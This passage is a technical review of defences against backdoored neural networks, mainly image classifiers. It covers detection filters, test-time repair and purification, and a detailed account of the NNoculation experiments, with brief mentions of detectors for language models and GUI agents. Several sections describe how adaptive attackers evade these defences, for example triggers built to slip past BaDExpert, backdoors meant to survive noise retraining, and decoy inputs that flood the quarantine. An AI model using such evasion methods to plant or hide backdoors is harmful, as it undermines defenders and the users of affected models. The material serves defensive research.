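The filter scores each input by dividing the fine-tuned copy's confidence in the suspect model's label by the expert's, and it rejects inputs with low scores. Suppose the suspect model classifies a triggered stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The expert might give that label a confidence of 0.95 and the copy only 0.05, so the score is about 0.05. For an ordinary stop sign, the confidences might be 0.1 and 0.9, which gives a score of 9. If the confidences were accurate probabilities, this ratio would be the best possible test, according to the Neyman–Pearson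 lemma in statistics. Since they are not, the published version uses a slightly modified score.

On CIFAR-10, with 2,000 clean images and a false alarm rate of 1%, BaDExpert cut the average ASR of the twelve attacks from 97.2% to 5.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 92.3%, as expected from rejecting 1% of clean inputs. The average AUROC was 99.0%, compared with 70.2% for STRIP. Neural Attention Distillation, a repair method in the same test, cut ASR to 6.7% but reduced clean accuracy to 86.1%. BaDExpert needs a reasonable supply of clean images. Its AUROC against the Hello Kitty blend fell from 99.2% with 2,000 images to 91.2% with 200 and 72.9% with 100.

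The defender needs the weights to make the two copies but never changes the model in service. The backdoor therefore remains, and an attacker who knows the method and can make their own expert may be able to evade detection. Xie and colleagues designed triggers that still activate the backdoor in the original model but not in the expert. One trigger succeeded on 94.5% of images and reduced BaDExpert's AUROC to 57.2%.

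They reply that such triggers have to be either more visible or less effective. However, this trigger's mask adds up to the equivalent of about 60 fully covered pixels, or 6% of the image, which is slightly smaller than the 8 × 8 pixel patch they used as the ordinary Trojan trigger in their main tests. The attacker therefore gives up very little.

### Repairing the model with live inputs

A filter has to catch every attack separately. *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2024) instead uses the attacker's images to find and remove the backdoor. The method starts with a batch of 100 unlabelled inputs, ten of which carry a trigger in the main experiments.

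The defender first tries to find some of those ten. For each image, the defender temporarily removes the neurons that respond to it most strongly, except those that matter most to the batch as a whole, and counts how many predictions in the batch change. If the image is clean, only some ordinary predictions change. If it carries the trigger, this also removes some neurons that the backdoor relies on, so the predictions for the other triggered images change as well. The defender keeps the six images for which the most predictions change.

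The second step measures how much each neuron contributes to the backdoor, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players:

φ_i = average over random orders of [V(S ∪ i) − V(S)]

The defender removes neurons one by one in a random order. *S* is the set of neurons left after neuron *i* is removed, and *V* measures the network's performance, so the bracket is the drop in performance from removing *i*. Guan and colleagues average this drop over 40 orders. They do this once for the backdoor, measuring performance as the share of the six suspicious images that keep their original prediction, and once for accuracy on the whole batch, using the model's own predictions as labels. The defender then permanently removes the neurons that contribute a lot to the backdoor and little to accuracy.

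Using a handful of real triggered images reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) across seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 88.2% to 2.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.7%. Fine-Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning each used 5% of the clean training data, which is thousands of images, and left average ASRs of 66.1% and 12.7%.

The repair depends on accurate detection. When Guan and colleagues chose the suspicious images at random, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 65.2% and clean accuracy dropped by 8.6 points. On another type of network, they got an ASR of 3.5% with their own detector and 31.0% with an older one. The method always picks six images, even from a batch with no triggers, and the random test suggests that pruning on that basis could damage a model that nobody was attacking.

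### Detection and purification in 2026

Several recent methods aim to remove the trigger from the image and then let the model answer as usual. This is called purification, and the defender can do it without access to the model's weights or any clean data from the same task.

*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) purifies every input. A separate model first lists what is in the picture. In the paper's example, a small patch makes the backdoored network classify a church as a dog, but the list still contains "church", "tower" and "sky". SemPurify then blurs the image to destroy the trigger, and a text-to-image model restores the detail using the list as a guide. The table gives the paper's averages over five attacks on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. ShrinkPad is a simple method that rescales the image, ZIP blurs and restores it without a list, and DataElixir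 restores only images it flags as suspicious.

| | No defence | ShrinkPad | ZIP | DataElixir | SemPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ASR | 89.9% | 20.3% | 6.6% | 34.4% | 3.2% |
| Average clean accuracy | 86.2% | 77.8% | 81.3% | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| Time per image | – | 0.005 s | 1.04 s | 15.3 s | 0.51 s |

DataElixir keeps clean accuracy high because it leaves most clean images unchanged, but any trigger it misses reaches the model intact. SemPurify misses fewer triggers but lowers accuracy on clean images. The drop was larger on traffic signs, where average clean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 90.8%.

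Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, try to limit this damage by changing only part of the image. Their method, TRIM, divides the image into regions and ignores any that cover more than a quarter of it, since these probably show the main object. It paints over each remaining region in turn and runs the model again. If the prediction changes, the region may contain a trigger, and TRIM paints over all such regions before the model makes its final prediction. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average ASR of five attacks from 97.9% to 3.8%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 85.8%.

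TRIM did worst on triggers that change from image to image, with an ASR of 16.3%. It did well on a blended trigger, but the main comparison used triggers of 3 × 3 pixels. That result is therefore weak evidence that TRIM would work against a faint pattern spread across a whole picture rather than contained in one region.

The two papers also report different results for ShrinkPad, a rival method they both tested. Against a patch attack with simulated physical changes on CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad left an ASR of 91.1% in Yu and colleagues' tests and 10.1% in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's. Because results for the same baseline can vary this much, comparisons that developers run themselves deserve some caution.

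Both methods rely on other pretrained models. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the model listing the contents must be trustworthy. A user who doubts one downloaded model therefore has to trust several others, although an attacker would have to compromise the right ones to exploit that trust.

Researchers have built similar filters for other kinds of data. *STEP* (2026), which presents an audio detector, lists two for text: ONION, which removes suspicious words from an input, and BEAT, which sends extra probes to a language model.

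### Why all-to-all attacks defeat some filters

STRIP works if the trigger overrides everything else in the image. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger does not do this, because the output also depends on what the image shows. Suppose the trigger makes the network classify a cat as a deer and a ship as a truck. When the defender blends a triggered cat with a clean ship, the network detects some features of each, and the trigger turns these into some probability for "deer" and some for "truck". The entropy is high, as it would be for a clean image, so STRIP lets the input through.

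Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP is also ineffective against triggers that work only on certain source classes. In their test, triggered and clean images differed in entropy, but a defender without triggered examples would not know where to set the threshold. STRIP succeeded against ten triggers with ten targets, but each of those triggers sent images from every class to a single target.

A filter does better against all-to-all attacks if it doesn't require a constant answer. TRIM only checks whether the prediction changes when a region of the input is removed, and it reduced the average ASR of three all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 4.6%, about the same as for attacks with one target. BaDExpert's AUROC was 95.5% against an all-to-all attack, a little below its usual 99.0%. The drop is probably because its expert has to recognise a cat before it can give the backdoor's answer,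 "deer", and training on wrong labels damages that ability.

### Running costs and false alarms

A filter uses computing power, delays predictions and mistakenly rejects some inputs for as long as the model is in service. With ten blends per input, STRIP added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds. Gao and colleagues reply that the blends can run in parallel. This shortens the delay, but STRIP still needs eleven predictions per input instead of one, while BaDExpert needs three.

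The relative slowdown can be smaller for slower models. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a detector for pretrained image encoders, added 3.2 seconds to a model that took 9.9 seconds, an increase of about 32%, which its developers consider acceptable. For language models, *STAR* (2026) argues that many detectors send repeated queries and are too slow for real-time services.

TRIM's most accurate version takes about seven seconds per photograph for repainting alone. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy offer a faster version with simpler components. TRIM also stores the regions it has already checked, so after 1,000 photographs only 28% of regions still needed repainting. Guan and colleagues argue that repairing the model once is better than slowing down every prediction. But the defender does not know when the first attack will come, so their detector may have to run for months before there is anything to repair.

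False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million images, 100 of them with triggers, and its filter rejects 1% of clean images and 95% of triggered ones. It will reject about 10,000 clean images and 95 triggered ones, so fewer than one in a hundred rejected images will have a trigger. Some filters reject far more than 1% of clean images. SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values and flags the image if the model's prediction stays the same. *RPP* (2026), which tested detectors on training sets, reports that SCALE-UP flagged every BadNets image but also 19.3% of the clean ones.

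Gao and colleagues reply that the user chooses the false alarm rate in advance. The chosen rate seems to hold reasonably well on new data. *IDEA* (2026), a detector for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, stayed near its 1% target on clean steps it had not seen. It also raised an alarm on 7.3% of steps where a trigger was present but the agent ignored it. Purification is another way to address false alarms, because a user whose image sets one off still gets a prediction, though a less reliable one.

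Triggered images that a defence misses may not always activate the backdoor. More than half of those that *BackdoorIDS* missed could not do so. Gao and colleagues also noticed that, in a small network, most of the triggered images that passed STRIP had lost their effect. In such cases, multiplying the baseline ASR by the false acceptance rate overstates the remaining danger.

### The exposure period

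The exposure period is the time between the first attack and when the defence has enough evidence to stop further attacks. A repair that learns from live inputs always has an exposure period, but a filter with a threshold set on clean images does not, because it can catch the first triggered input.

In Guan and colleagues' main experiments, the batch contains ten triggered images, and the backdoor works on about 88% of them, so around nine attacks have succeeded by the time the repair begins. If a share *p* of inputs carries the trigger, a defender who needs *k* triggered examples must wait for about *k* ÷ *p* inputs. Collecting ten examples takes about 100 inputs when one in ten is triggered, and about 100,000 when one in 10,000 is.

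For rare attacks, they pool several batches. When 1% of inputs carried the trigger, combining 20 batches and two detectors reduced average ASR to 5.7%, but clean accuracy fell to 84.5%. About 20 triggered images would have arrived by the time 20 batches had been collected. That might be tolerable for a photo-sorting service, but not for a face-recognition door lock, because an intruder needs to succeed only once.

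A defender can shorten the wait by learning more from each suspicious image. Zhou and colleagues search a live input for the smallest rectangle that determines the prediction and paste it onto clean images. If this changes the model's predictions for those images, the rectangle probably contains the trigger, and the defender can retrain the model to ignore it. In principle, one image is enough, and it supplies the real trigger, whereas Neural Cleanse has to reconstruct a substitute. The search suits patch triggers but would work poorly on a trigger that covers the whole image.

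Learning from live inputs also means storing them, at least for a while. STRIP can discard each image after testing it, but Guan and colleagues' method has to keep a batch, and Veldanda and colleagues' NNoculation quarantines suspicious inputs and later uses them for retraining. In a face-recognition system, the stored inputs are photographs of people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong if attacks are rare.

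Some defenses need to store little data. Guan and colleagues' repair worked about as well with 50 images as with 100, and TRIM stores numerical descriptions of image regions instead of the images themselves. But pooling 20 batches means keeping 2,000 images, and the rarer the attack, the more of its users' images a service would have to keep.

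## Combining both stages: the NNoculation experiments

Repair before deployment is hard to compare with repair in service when every paper uses its own networks, triggers and clean images. The most direct comparison comes from NNoculation, a two-stage defence that Veldanda and colleagues first released in 2020 and published in 2021. They measured the same backdoored networks as the attacker supplied them, after a repair that used only clean images, and after a second repair that also used inputs from service. The first repair adds noise to the clean images and retrains the network on them. The second retrains it on images that carry a reconstruction of the attacker's trigger.

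### Noise retraining before deployment

Two failures of earlier repairs led to this design. Fine-Pruning works only if the backdoor occupies neurons that clean images leave inactive. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, trained a face-recognition network with the sunglasses trigger from the Fine-Pruning experiments, but with different training settings. Clean images activated the backdoor neurons too, so pruning did not work. Neural Cleanse looks for a small trigger, and sunglasses are large, so the triggers it reconstructed had the wrong size, shape and colour.

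However, when the testers gave Neural Cleanse the target class, it sometimes found a fragment of the real trigger, and retraining on that fragment still lowered the attack success rate (ASR). This suggested to Veldanda and colleagues that a defender could weaken a backdoor without finding its trigger. Random noise might be enough if some of it resembled part of the trigger.

To make a noisy image, the defender replaces between 10% and 60% of the pixels, chosen at random, with random values and keeps the label. The defender then trains the suspect network on both clean and noisy images, usually at a higher learning rate than the attacker used. Noise activates some of the neurons that clean images leave inactive, so training can change those neurons. The high learning rate moves all the weights further from the attacker's values. Both measures also damage the network's normal behaviour, so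 the defender uses a grid search to find the strongest settings that lower validation accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points.

In an earlier version of the paper, Veldanda and colleagues report figures that help separate the effects of noise and learning rate. On the sunglasses network, the learning rate mattered at least as much as the noise. With 10% noise and the attacker's learning rate, the network kept an ASR of 98.2%. Raising the noise to 60% cut the ASR to 22.9%, while keeping the noise at 10% and multiplying the learning rate by six cut it to 0%. Accuracy on the defender's images, initially 97.4%, fell to 91.5% with the extra noise and 90.6% with the higher learning rate.

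### Trigger retraining in service

After noise retraining, the defender keeps the original network and runs it alongside the repaired one. The user always receives the repaired network's prediction, and the defender quarantines any input on which the two networks disagree. The original network serves only as a detector, which it can do because its backdoor still works. It classifies a stop sign with the trigger as a speed-limit sign, so the defender quarantines the image if the repaired network predicts any other class.

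The defender can't simply retrain on the quarantined images, because nobody has labelled them. The repaired network's predictions are a poor substitute for labels, since the network may have stopped choosing the attacker's class for a triggered image without learning to choose the right one.

NNoculation gets around this by adding the trigger to images whose labels the defender already knows. Once the quarantine holds 200 images, the defender uses them and 500 clean validation images to train a CycleGAN, a system that translates images from one style to another. One of its two generators learns to make clean images look like quarantined ones, and the other learns the reverse. Each generator trains against a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Training also penalizes the generators if an image that has passed through both no longer resembles the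 original, which discourages the first generator from replacing the whole face when adding a pair of sunglasses would do.

A CycleGAN does not need matching pairs of images, which is useful because the defender never sees the same photograph with and without the trigger. It can probably also tolerate some clean images in the quarantine, because those vary in many ways, while the triggered images all share a pattern.

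The defender then runs the clean validation images through the generator, keeps their correct labels, and retrains both networks on the generated images and the clean originals. The defender redeploys both networks together so they can later quarantine inputs with a different trigger.

### Results before and after each repair

In the main experiments, 20% of the inputs after deployment carried a trigger. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in per cent. For networks with three triggers, the ASR is that of the most successful trigger at each point.

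| Task and trigger | Original network | After noise retraining | After trigger retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all-to-all attack | 97.76 / 95.91 | 95.30 / 0 | 96.21 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10, red square with yellow triangle | 87.71 / 99.90 | 83.60 / 4.36 | 84.14 / 2.31 |
| Traffic signs, Post-it | 95.46 / 99.82 | 92.90 / 13.37 | 93.01 / 0 |
| Traffic signs, colour filter | 95.08 / 90.06 | 93.26 / 3.28 | 92.30 / 3.24 |
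| YouTube Face, sunglasses | 97.89 / 99.98 | 94.18 / 35.22 | 92.03 / 0 |
| YouTube Face, lipstick | 97.19 / 91.51 | 93.99 / 32.34 | 93.15 / 0 |
| YouTube Face, three triggers, one target | 95.84 / 100 | 92.81 / 36.5 | 92.37 / 1.9 |
| YouTube Face, three triggers, three targets | 95.93 / 100 | 92.20 / 30.0 | 91.48 / 1.2 |
| ImageNet, red square | 71.88 / 100 | 69.14 / 43.45 | 68.27 / 0 |

Noise retraining weakened every backdoor but left about a third of attacks working on the face-recognition networks, and more on ImageNet. Trigger retraining made the most difference on those networks. It added almost nothing against the colour filter, where noise had already reduced the ASR to about 3%, and nothing on the digits, where no attack remained. The real trigger is therefore most useful when a repair without it has partly failed, which a defender cannot measure before deployment.

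The second repair recovered about a point of clean accuracy on the digits but lowered it by another two on the sunglasses network. Over the eight networks other than ImageNet, the two repairs together lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 5.9 points, averaging 3.5.

Some of the 0% ASRs seem slightly too low. After both repairs, the digit network still misclassifies 3.8% of ordinary digits, so accidental errors alone would be expected to produce an ASR of about 0.4%. It is safer to read these results as very low ASRs than as proof that nothing of the backdoor remains.

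Veldanda and colleagues also tested a clean-label attack on handwritten digits and an attack with an imperceptible trigger on digits and traffic signs. Noise retraining reduced the ASR of the clean-label attack from 100% to 2.7%, and trigger retraining reduced it to 0%. Noise retraining alone reduced the ASR of the imperceptible attack to 0% on both tasks, though it lowered clean accuracy on the digits from 98.7% to 93.5%. Veldanda and colleagues confirmed that pruning, STRIP and Neural Cleanse fail against the imperceptible attack.

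### Comparison with Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse and STRIP

Veldanda and colleagues ran three of the defences described earlier on the same networks. The table again gives clean accuracy followed by ASR. The STRIP figures are calculated, using the formulas given earlier, from its false acceptance rates when it rejects 5% of clean inputs. An asterisk marks results where the testers told Neural Cleanse the attacker's target class.

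| Task and trigger | Fine-Pruning | Neural Cleanse | STRIP | NNoculation, both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all-to-all | 91.3 / 2.2 | failed | 92.9 / 94.4 | 96.2 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10, two shapes | 78.8 / 42.3 | 88.6 / 99.8* | 83.3 / 22.2 | 84.1 / 2.3 |
| Traffic signs, Post-it | 92.3 / 24.1 | 95.2 / 12.4 | 90.7 / 90.1 | 93.0 / 0 |
| Traffic signs, colour filter | 88.4 / 3.8 | 95.8 / 29.0 | 90.3 / 88.6 | 92.3 / 3.2 |
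| Faces, sunglasses | 91.4 / 30.1 | 95.7 / 38.1* | 93.0 / 7.6 | 92.0 / 0 |
| Faces, lipstick | 91.6 / 1.7 | 97.1 / 28.4* | 92.3 / 14.7 | 93.2 / 0 |

Neural Cleanse identified the right target class in only two of the eight networks tested, both trained on traffic signs. In the other networks where it produced a result, it had help that a real defender would not get, and it still removed less of the backdoor than NNoculation did. However, it usually kept more clean accuracy, so a user who cared mainly about that might prefer its result on the colour filter, even with an ASR of 29%.

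NNoculation's final result is Pareto optimal on all eight networks, meaning that no rival running without such help did at least as well on both measures and better on one. This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because any defence that alone has the lowest ASR on a network is Pareto optimal there, however much accuracy it loses. The accuracy and ASR figures are better evidence. On the Post-it attack, for example, NNoculation had higher accuracy and a much lower ASR than Fine-Pruning.

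Most of this advantage comes from the triggered inputs. Before deployment, the comparison is closer. Fine-Pruning reduced the lipstick attack's ASR to 1.7%, while noise retraining left it at 32.3%, but Fine-Pruning also lost more clean accuracy (5.6 points against 3.2). A fairer test of the second stage would have run each rival's repaired network alongside the original one and used it to collect quarantined inputs too. Veldanda and colleagues themselves call their second stage complementary to any defence before deployment.

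STRIP also uses live inputs, and its results varied widely with the kind of attack. It caught more than nine in ten images with sunglasses but almost none in the all-to-all attack, which breaks its main assumption that a trigger sends every image to one class. Its failure on the Post-it is harder to explain, since this trigger does send every image to one class. The sticker may have been too small to survive the blending. The choice of settings may also have contributed, since STRIP's own developers had reported very few misses.

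Two other competing methods, ABS and Meta Neural Trojan Detection, only detect whether a network has a backdoor. ABS looks for a single neuron that controls the backdoor, and it missed the CIFAR-10 network whose backdoor activates only when both shapes are present. Meta Neural Trojan Detection detected the digit and Post-it attacks with near certainty, but gave the four face-recognition networks probabilities between 49% and 56%, little better than chance.

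### Less clean data and a worse first repair

Noise retraining and the CycleGAN both use the clean validation data, so a shortage affects both stages of NNoculation. This is clearest for the sunglasses network, where a quarter of the validation set is only about two images per person.

| Share of validation data used | After noise retraining (clean accuracy / ASR) | After trigger retraining (clean accuracy / ASR) |
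|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95.23 / 87.37 | 85.58 / 33.71 |
| 50% | 95.08 / 72.29 | 87.60 / 11.12 |
| 75% | 94.39 / 61.73 | 90.05 / 2.31 |
| 100% | 94.18 / 35.22 | 92.03 / 0 |

Veldanda and colleagues highlight the ASR of about 33% with the smallest set, but the loss of accuracy is at least as serious. The network's accuracy fell from 97.89% to 85.58%, so it failed to recognise about one face in seven. Tasks with more data per class did better on both measures. With a quarter of its validation data, the ImageNet network reached an ASR of 0% and lost 5.4 points of clean accuracy. The lipstick network reached an ASR of 3.8% but lost 8.8 points.

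Trigger retraining seems to depend less on the quality of the first repair. In their earlier version, Veldanda and colleagues took three differently repaired copies of the sunglasses network, with ASRs of 40.6%, 15.1% and 4.3%, and used each to fill a quarantine. After the second repair, all three had an ASR of about 1% or less. Results were similar for the lipstick and Post-it triggers. However, half of all inputs in these experiments carried a trigger, so even a repaired network that missed 40% of the attacks would fill the quarantine mostly with triggered images.

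### How many attacks succeed before the second repair

The share of triggered inputs affects what the CycleGAN learns from. When Veldanda and colleagues varied this share for the sunglasses network, the final ASR dropped almost to zero once the share exceeded about 4%. Other networks may have different thresholds. In the earlier version, which trained the CycleGAN after a fixed number of inputs, the generated images began to show good triggers at a share of 6%.

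To estimate what the defender faces at 4%, suppose noise retraining stops 65% of triggered inputs, as it did for the sunglasses, and 5% of clean inputs enter quarantine by mistake. The 5% is an assumption. It is reasonable because the original sunglasses network misclassifies 2.1% of clean images and the repaired one 5.8%, so the two must disagree on 3.7% to 7.9% of those images.

Out of 1,000 inputs, 40 carry the trigger. The two networks disagree on 26 of these, which go to quarantine, and the other 14 attacks succeed. The 960 clean inputs add 48 more images to the quarantine by mistake, which makes 74 in total. In general, if a share *p* of inputs carries the trigger, the networks catch a share *c* of those and wrongly quarantine a share *f* of clean inputs, then:

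inputs needed = 200 ÷ [p · c + (1 − p) · f]

successful attacks = inputs needed × p × (1 − c)

When 4% of inputs are triggered, the quarantine fills after about 2,700 inputs. By then, about 38 attacks have succeeded, and about 35% of the quarantined images are triggered. The table gives the same calculation for other shares of triggered inputs.

| Inputs with the trigger | Inputs needed | Triggered share of quarantine | Successful attacks |
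|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,180 | 76% | 82 |
| 4% | 2,700 | 35% | 38 |
| 1% | 3,570 | 12% | 12.5 |
| 0.1% | 3,950 | 1% | 1.4 |

The top row matches the main experiments, in which three quarters of the quarantined images would contain the trigger under these assumptions. In the bottom row, only two or three of the 200 images contain the trigger, and the CycleGAN could hardly learn it from so few. Mistakes on clean inputs still fill the quarantine, so the defender can infer little from its size about whether an attack is under way.

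Veldanda and colleagues argue that frequent attacks supply the data needed to repair the network, while rare ones do little harm. Their measure of harm is the ASR multiplied by the share of inputs that carry a trigger. This makes sense for an attacker who wants to cause many errors, such as a spammer, but much less for the intruder at a face-recognition door lock, who loses nothing by attacking rarely. The noise-retrained sunglasses network would let such an intruder in about one time in three.

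The exposure period continues after the quarantine is full, because the defender still has to train the CycleGAN. Veldanda and colleagues did this with 200 passes over its images on a desktop computer with one graphics card. If training takes five hours and the service receives 1,000 inputs an hour, 4% of them with the trigger, another 70 attacks succeed during training, nearly twice as many as while the quarantine was filling. The defender could take the service offline, but because of the mistakes on clean images, they would sometimes do so unnecessarily. Each input also needs a prediction from both networks until the second repair is ready.

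A better first repair would prevent far more of these successful attacks than a faster CycleGAN would. If 4% of inputs were triggered, the first repair stopped 99% of them, and the two networks disagreed on only 2% of clean inputs, the quarantine would fill after about 3,400 inputs. Only one or two attacks would succeed in that time, and two thirds of the quarantined images would contain the trigger. Some repairs developed since 2021 have reportedly achieved similar results, but they might not do so on the sunglasses network.

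Newer methods for deployed models also learn from fewer examples. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a trigger shifts an image's internal representation in a roughly constant direction. FIRE estimates this direction by comparing suspicious images with clean ones and with blurred or recoloured copies of the suspicious images. It then subtracts the direction while the network processes the next suspicious image, without changing the weights. By the tenth triggered input, FIRE recovered the right class more often than ZIP, the blur-and-restore method, in 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network.

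FIRE takes less than 30 milliseconds per image and starts to improve with the first few attacks rather than the two-hundredth image. Its accuracy on triggered images varies widely. On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger, it reached 86.2% by the tenth input, but on traffic signs with a warping trigger it reached only 42.3%. FIRE also needs a separate detector, and its main experiments assume that every image the detector flags is triggered. In the NNoculation example above, only 35% of the quarantined images would be triggered.

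*Mudjacking* (2024) starts from a single misclassified input. The defender pairs it with a reference input, calculates how much each pixel or word contributes to the difference between the model's representations of the two, and treats the largest contributors as the trigger. This avoids waiting for 200 images, but someone first has to notice the misclassification.

### Attackers who know about NNoculation

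Veldanda and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker expects the defender to retrain the network with noise, and so adds noisy images to the original training data to make the network learn the backdoor and the noise together. After both repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) was at most 3.5% on all eight networks.

However, the attack was not a very demanding test. On six of the eight networks, noise retraining removed more of the backdoor than it had without the countermeasure. The resulting ASR was 19.8% for sunglasses, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary attack, and 0% for the Post-it, compared with 13.4%. The attacker gained noticeably only with the two-shape trigger on CIFAR-10, where the countermeasure raised the ASR after noise retraining from 4.4% to 25.5%. Adding noise also lowered clean accuracy by about five points on each of the three-trigger networks, which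 might make a user suspicious.

The other attacker holds a trigger in reserve. A face-recognition network had three backdoor triggers (lipstick, coloured eyebrows and sunglasses), each with its own target. The attacker first used lipstick and eyebrows, and one round of trigger retraining reduced the ASR for both to 0%. The attacker then switched to sunglasses, and a second round removed that trigger. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.8 points over the two rounds.

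This is good evidence that a defender can repeat the repair, but the reserve trigger was already weak. Its ASR was 13.8% after noise retraining and 6.7% after the first round of trigger retraining, before the defender had seen any examples of it. A trigger whose ASR stayed at 40% would have done more damage in the meantime.

Neither experiment tests a backdoor designed to survive noise retraining. Such a backdoor would also defeat the second stage, because both networks would assign a triggered image to the attacker's class and the image would never enter quarantine. If the first repair stopped only 5% of triggered inputs in the 4% example, then by the time the quarantine held 200 images, about eight of them would contain the trigger and about 150 attacks would have succeeded.

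Veldanda and colleagues reply that a defender can always raise the learning rate, and they leave more advanced adaptive attacks to future work. A high enough learning rate will remove almost any backdoor, but raising it also lowers accuracy, so the attacker only needs a backdoor that survives until the defender reaches the accuracy budget.

An attacker could also interfere with the quarantine by sending many odd images without a trigger. The two networks might disagree on these images, which would fill the quarantine with useless examples. The CycleGAN might then learn to reproduce the decoys, and the defender would retrain on those while the attacker held back the real trigger. Judging by the sequential experiment, later rounds could still pick up the trigger, but the defender would have to fill a new quarantine and train the CycleGAN again each time.

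### How general the results are

Veldanda and colleagues present NNoculation as a general defence that makes few assumptions about the attack. One way to judge this claim is by the standards in a 2020 review by Veldanda and Garg, who both worked on NNoculation. They criticised earlier defences for being tested in too few attack settings, assuming too much about the trigger or its target, and neglecting adaptive attacks.

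NNoculation does well on the range of triggers and targets, handling stickers, a colour filter, combinations and all-to-all attacks without the defender having to specify which to expect. It also does fairly well on attack settings. In the earlier version, Veldanda and colleagues retrained 11 variants of the sunglasses, lipstick and Post-it networks with different batch sizes, optimisers and learning rates, then applied noise retraining to each. The ASR fell to 6.5% or less in eight variants and to between 12% and 31% in the other three. The adaptive tests are the weakest part, for the reasons above.

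NNoculation still rests on some assumptions, most importantly that noise retraining removes enough of the backdoor for the two networks to disagree. The defender also needs live inputs with many triggers, a useful amount of clean data, and the computing power to train a CycleGAN. Veldanda and colleagues suggest Fine-Pruning for defenders without that power, but note that it does not work against a broad range of attacks. All the attackers they tested poisoned training data, and they acknowledge that an attacker could instead edit the finished weights to evade the defence.

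The comparison with other defences also has limits. It covers repairs and filters from 2018 and 2019, and Veldanda and colleagues chose the settings for all of them. They say they did their best to optimise each one, but many offered no simple way to trade accuracy for a lower ASR. Fine-Pruning's scores changed considerably between the team's papers, so its place in the ranking is uncertain. The experiments give stronger evidence that real triggered inputs improved NNoculation's own repair than that NNoculation is the best way to use those inputs.

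All the experiments use images. Replacing random pixels has no direct equivalent in text, where swapping random words can change the meaning and make the old label wrong. CycleGANs are also designed for images. *Mudjacking* is easier to adapt to text because it scores individual parts of an input, and the defender can score words in the same way as pixels.

Disagreement between two models must be defined differently outside classification. World models, for example, predict how an environment will change, and robots and other agents can use them to plan. Two world models will rarely make identical predictions, so a defender would have to decide how large a difference should send an input to quarantine. *When the World Lies* (2026) studies attacks on these models. It tests repairs before deployment and filters during deployment as separate options, and measures harm by how much worse an agent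 performs when the trigger appears.

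## How a defender can choose settings without seeing the trigger

NNoculation's noise retraining, like every other repair, has settings that someone must choose. A higher learning rate, a higher pruning threshold or more epochs (passes over the training images) will usually remove more of a backdoor, but also more of the model's clean accuracy. If *B* is the accuracy budget and *s* is a combination of settings, the defender wants to solve:

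minimise ASR(s), subject to CA(original) − CA(s) ≤ B

Before deployment, the defender can estimate both accuracies from clean validation data but can't measure ASR(s) without the trigger. One substitute is the strength of the repair, on the assumption that a stronger repair removes more of the backdoor. Another is the attack success rate of a backdoor that the defender has planted. The defender can also copy settings that worked for other people. Researchers who know the trigger can choose settings using the real ASR, which is called oracle selection.

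### Using up an accuracy budget

Veldanda and colleagues make the repair as strong as they can without losing too much accuracy. They retrain the suspect network with every combination of several learning rates and noise levels, and discard any network whose accuracy falls too far. Of the rest, they keep those retrained at the highest learning rate, then choose the one retrained with the most noise.

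The table shows their results for the traffic-sign network whose trigger is a colour filter called Gotham. The original network's accuracy was 91.34% and the repair could lower it by at most 3 percentage points, so a repaired network needed at least 88.34%. Networks that met this minimum are in bold.

| Learning rate | 10% of pixels noisy | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
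| 0.001 | **92.55** | **93.30** | **93.39** | **92.09** | **92.46** | **93.58** |
| 0.003 | 86.79 | 88.27 | **88.46** | **90.41** | **89.02** | **88.46** |
| 0.004 | 85.30 | 87.53 | 85.30 | 86.04 | 87.06 | **88.46** |
| 0.005 | 81.86 | 80.00 | 87.72 | 81.39 | 82.13 | 86.13 |
| 0.006 | 83.90 | 81.48 | 83.72 | 82.41 | 83.62 | 84.65 |

No network trained at a learning rate of 0.005 or 0.006 is accurate enough. The highest remaining rate is 0.004, where only the network with 60% noise qualifies, so the defender chooses that one.

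The chosen setting qualifies by just 0.12 points, and a slightly different budget would have changed the choice. With a budget of 2.5 points, the defender would have chosen a learning rate of 0.003 and 50% noise, and with 4 points, a learning rate of 0.005 and 30% noise. Accuracy also varies erratically across the grid, so the choice depends partly on luck. At a learning rate of 0.005, accuracy rises from 80.00% to 87.72% as the noise increases from 20% to 30%, then drops again.

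These are validation figures, and the loss on new images can differ. The chosen network lost 2.9 points on the validation images and 1.8 on test images. Five of the eight main networks exceeded the 3-point budget on test images, losing up to 4.1 points. A digit network whose attacker had prepared for the defence by training with noise lost 9.4 points. A defender who cannot accept a loss of more than 3 points should therefore choose a smaller budget or keep some clean images aside for a final check.

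The rule also assumes that stronger settings remove more of the backdoor. This was broadly true in Veldanda and colleagues' experiments, with exceptions. They compared the full rule with a version that added noise but kept the attacker's learning rate. Raising the learning rate reduced the ASR from 71.7% to 35.2% for sunglasses and from 38.7% to 13.4% for the Post-it. For lipstick, it increased the ASR from 24.3% to 32.3% and slightly lowered accuracy. The weaker setting would have been better in that case, but the defender could not have learned this from the validation data.

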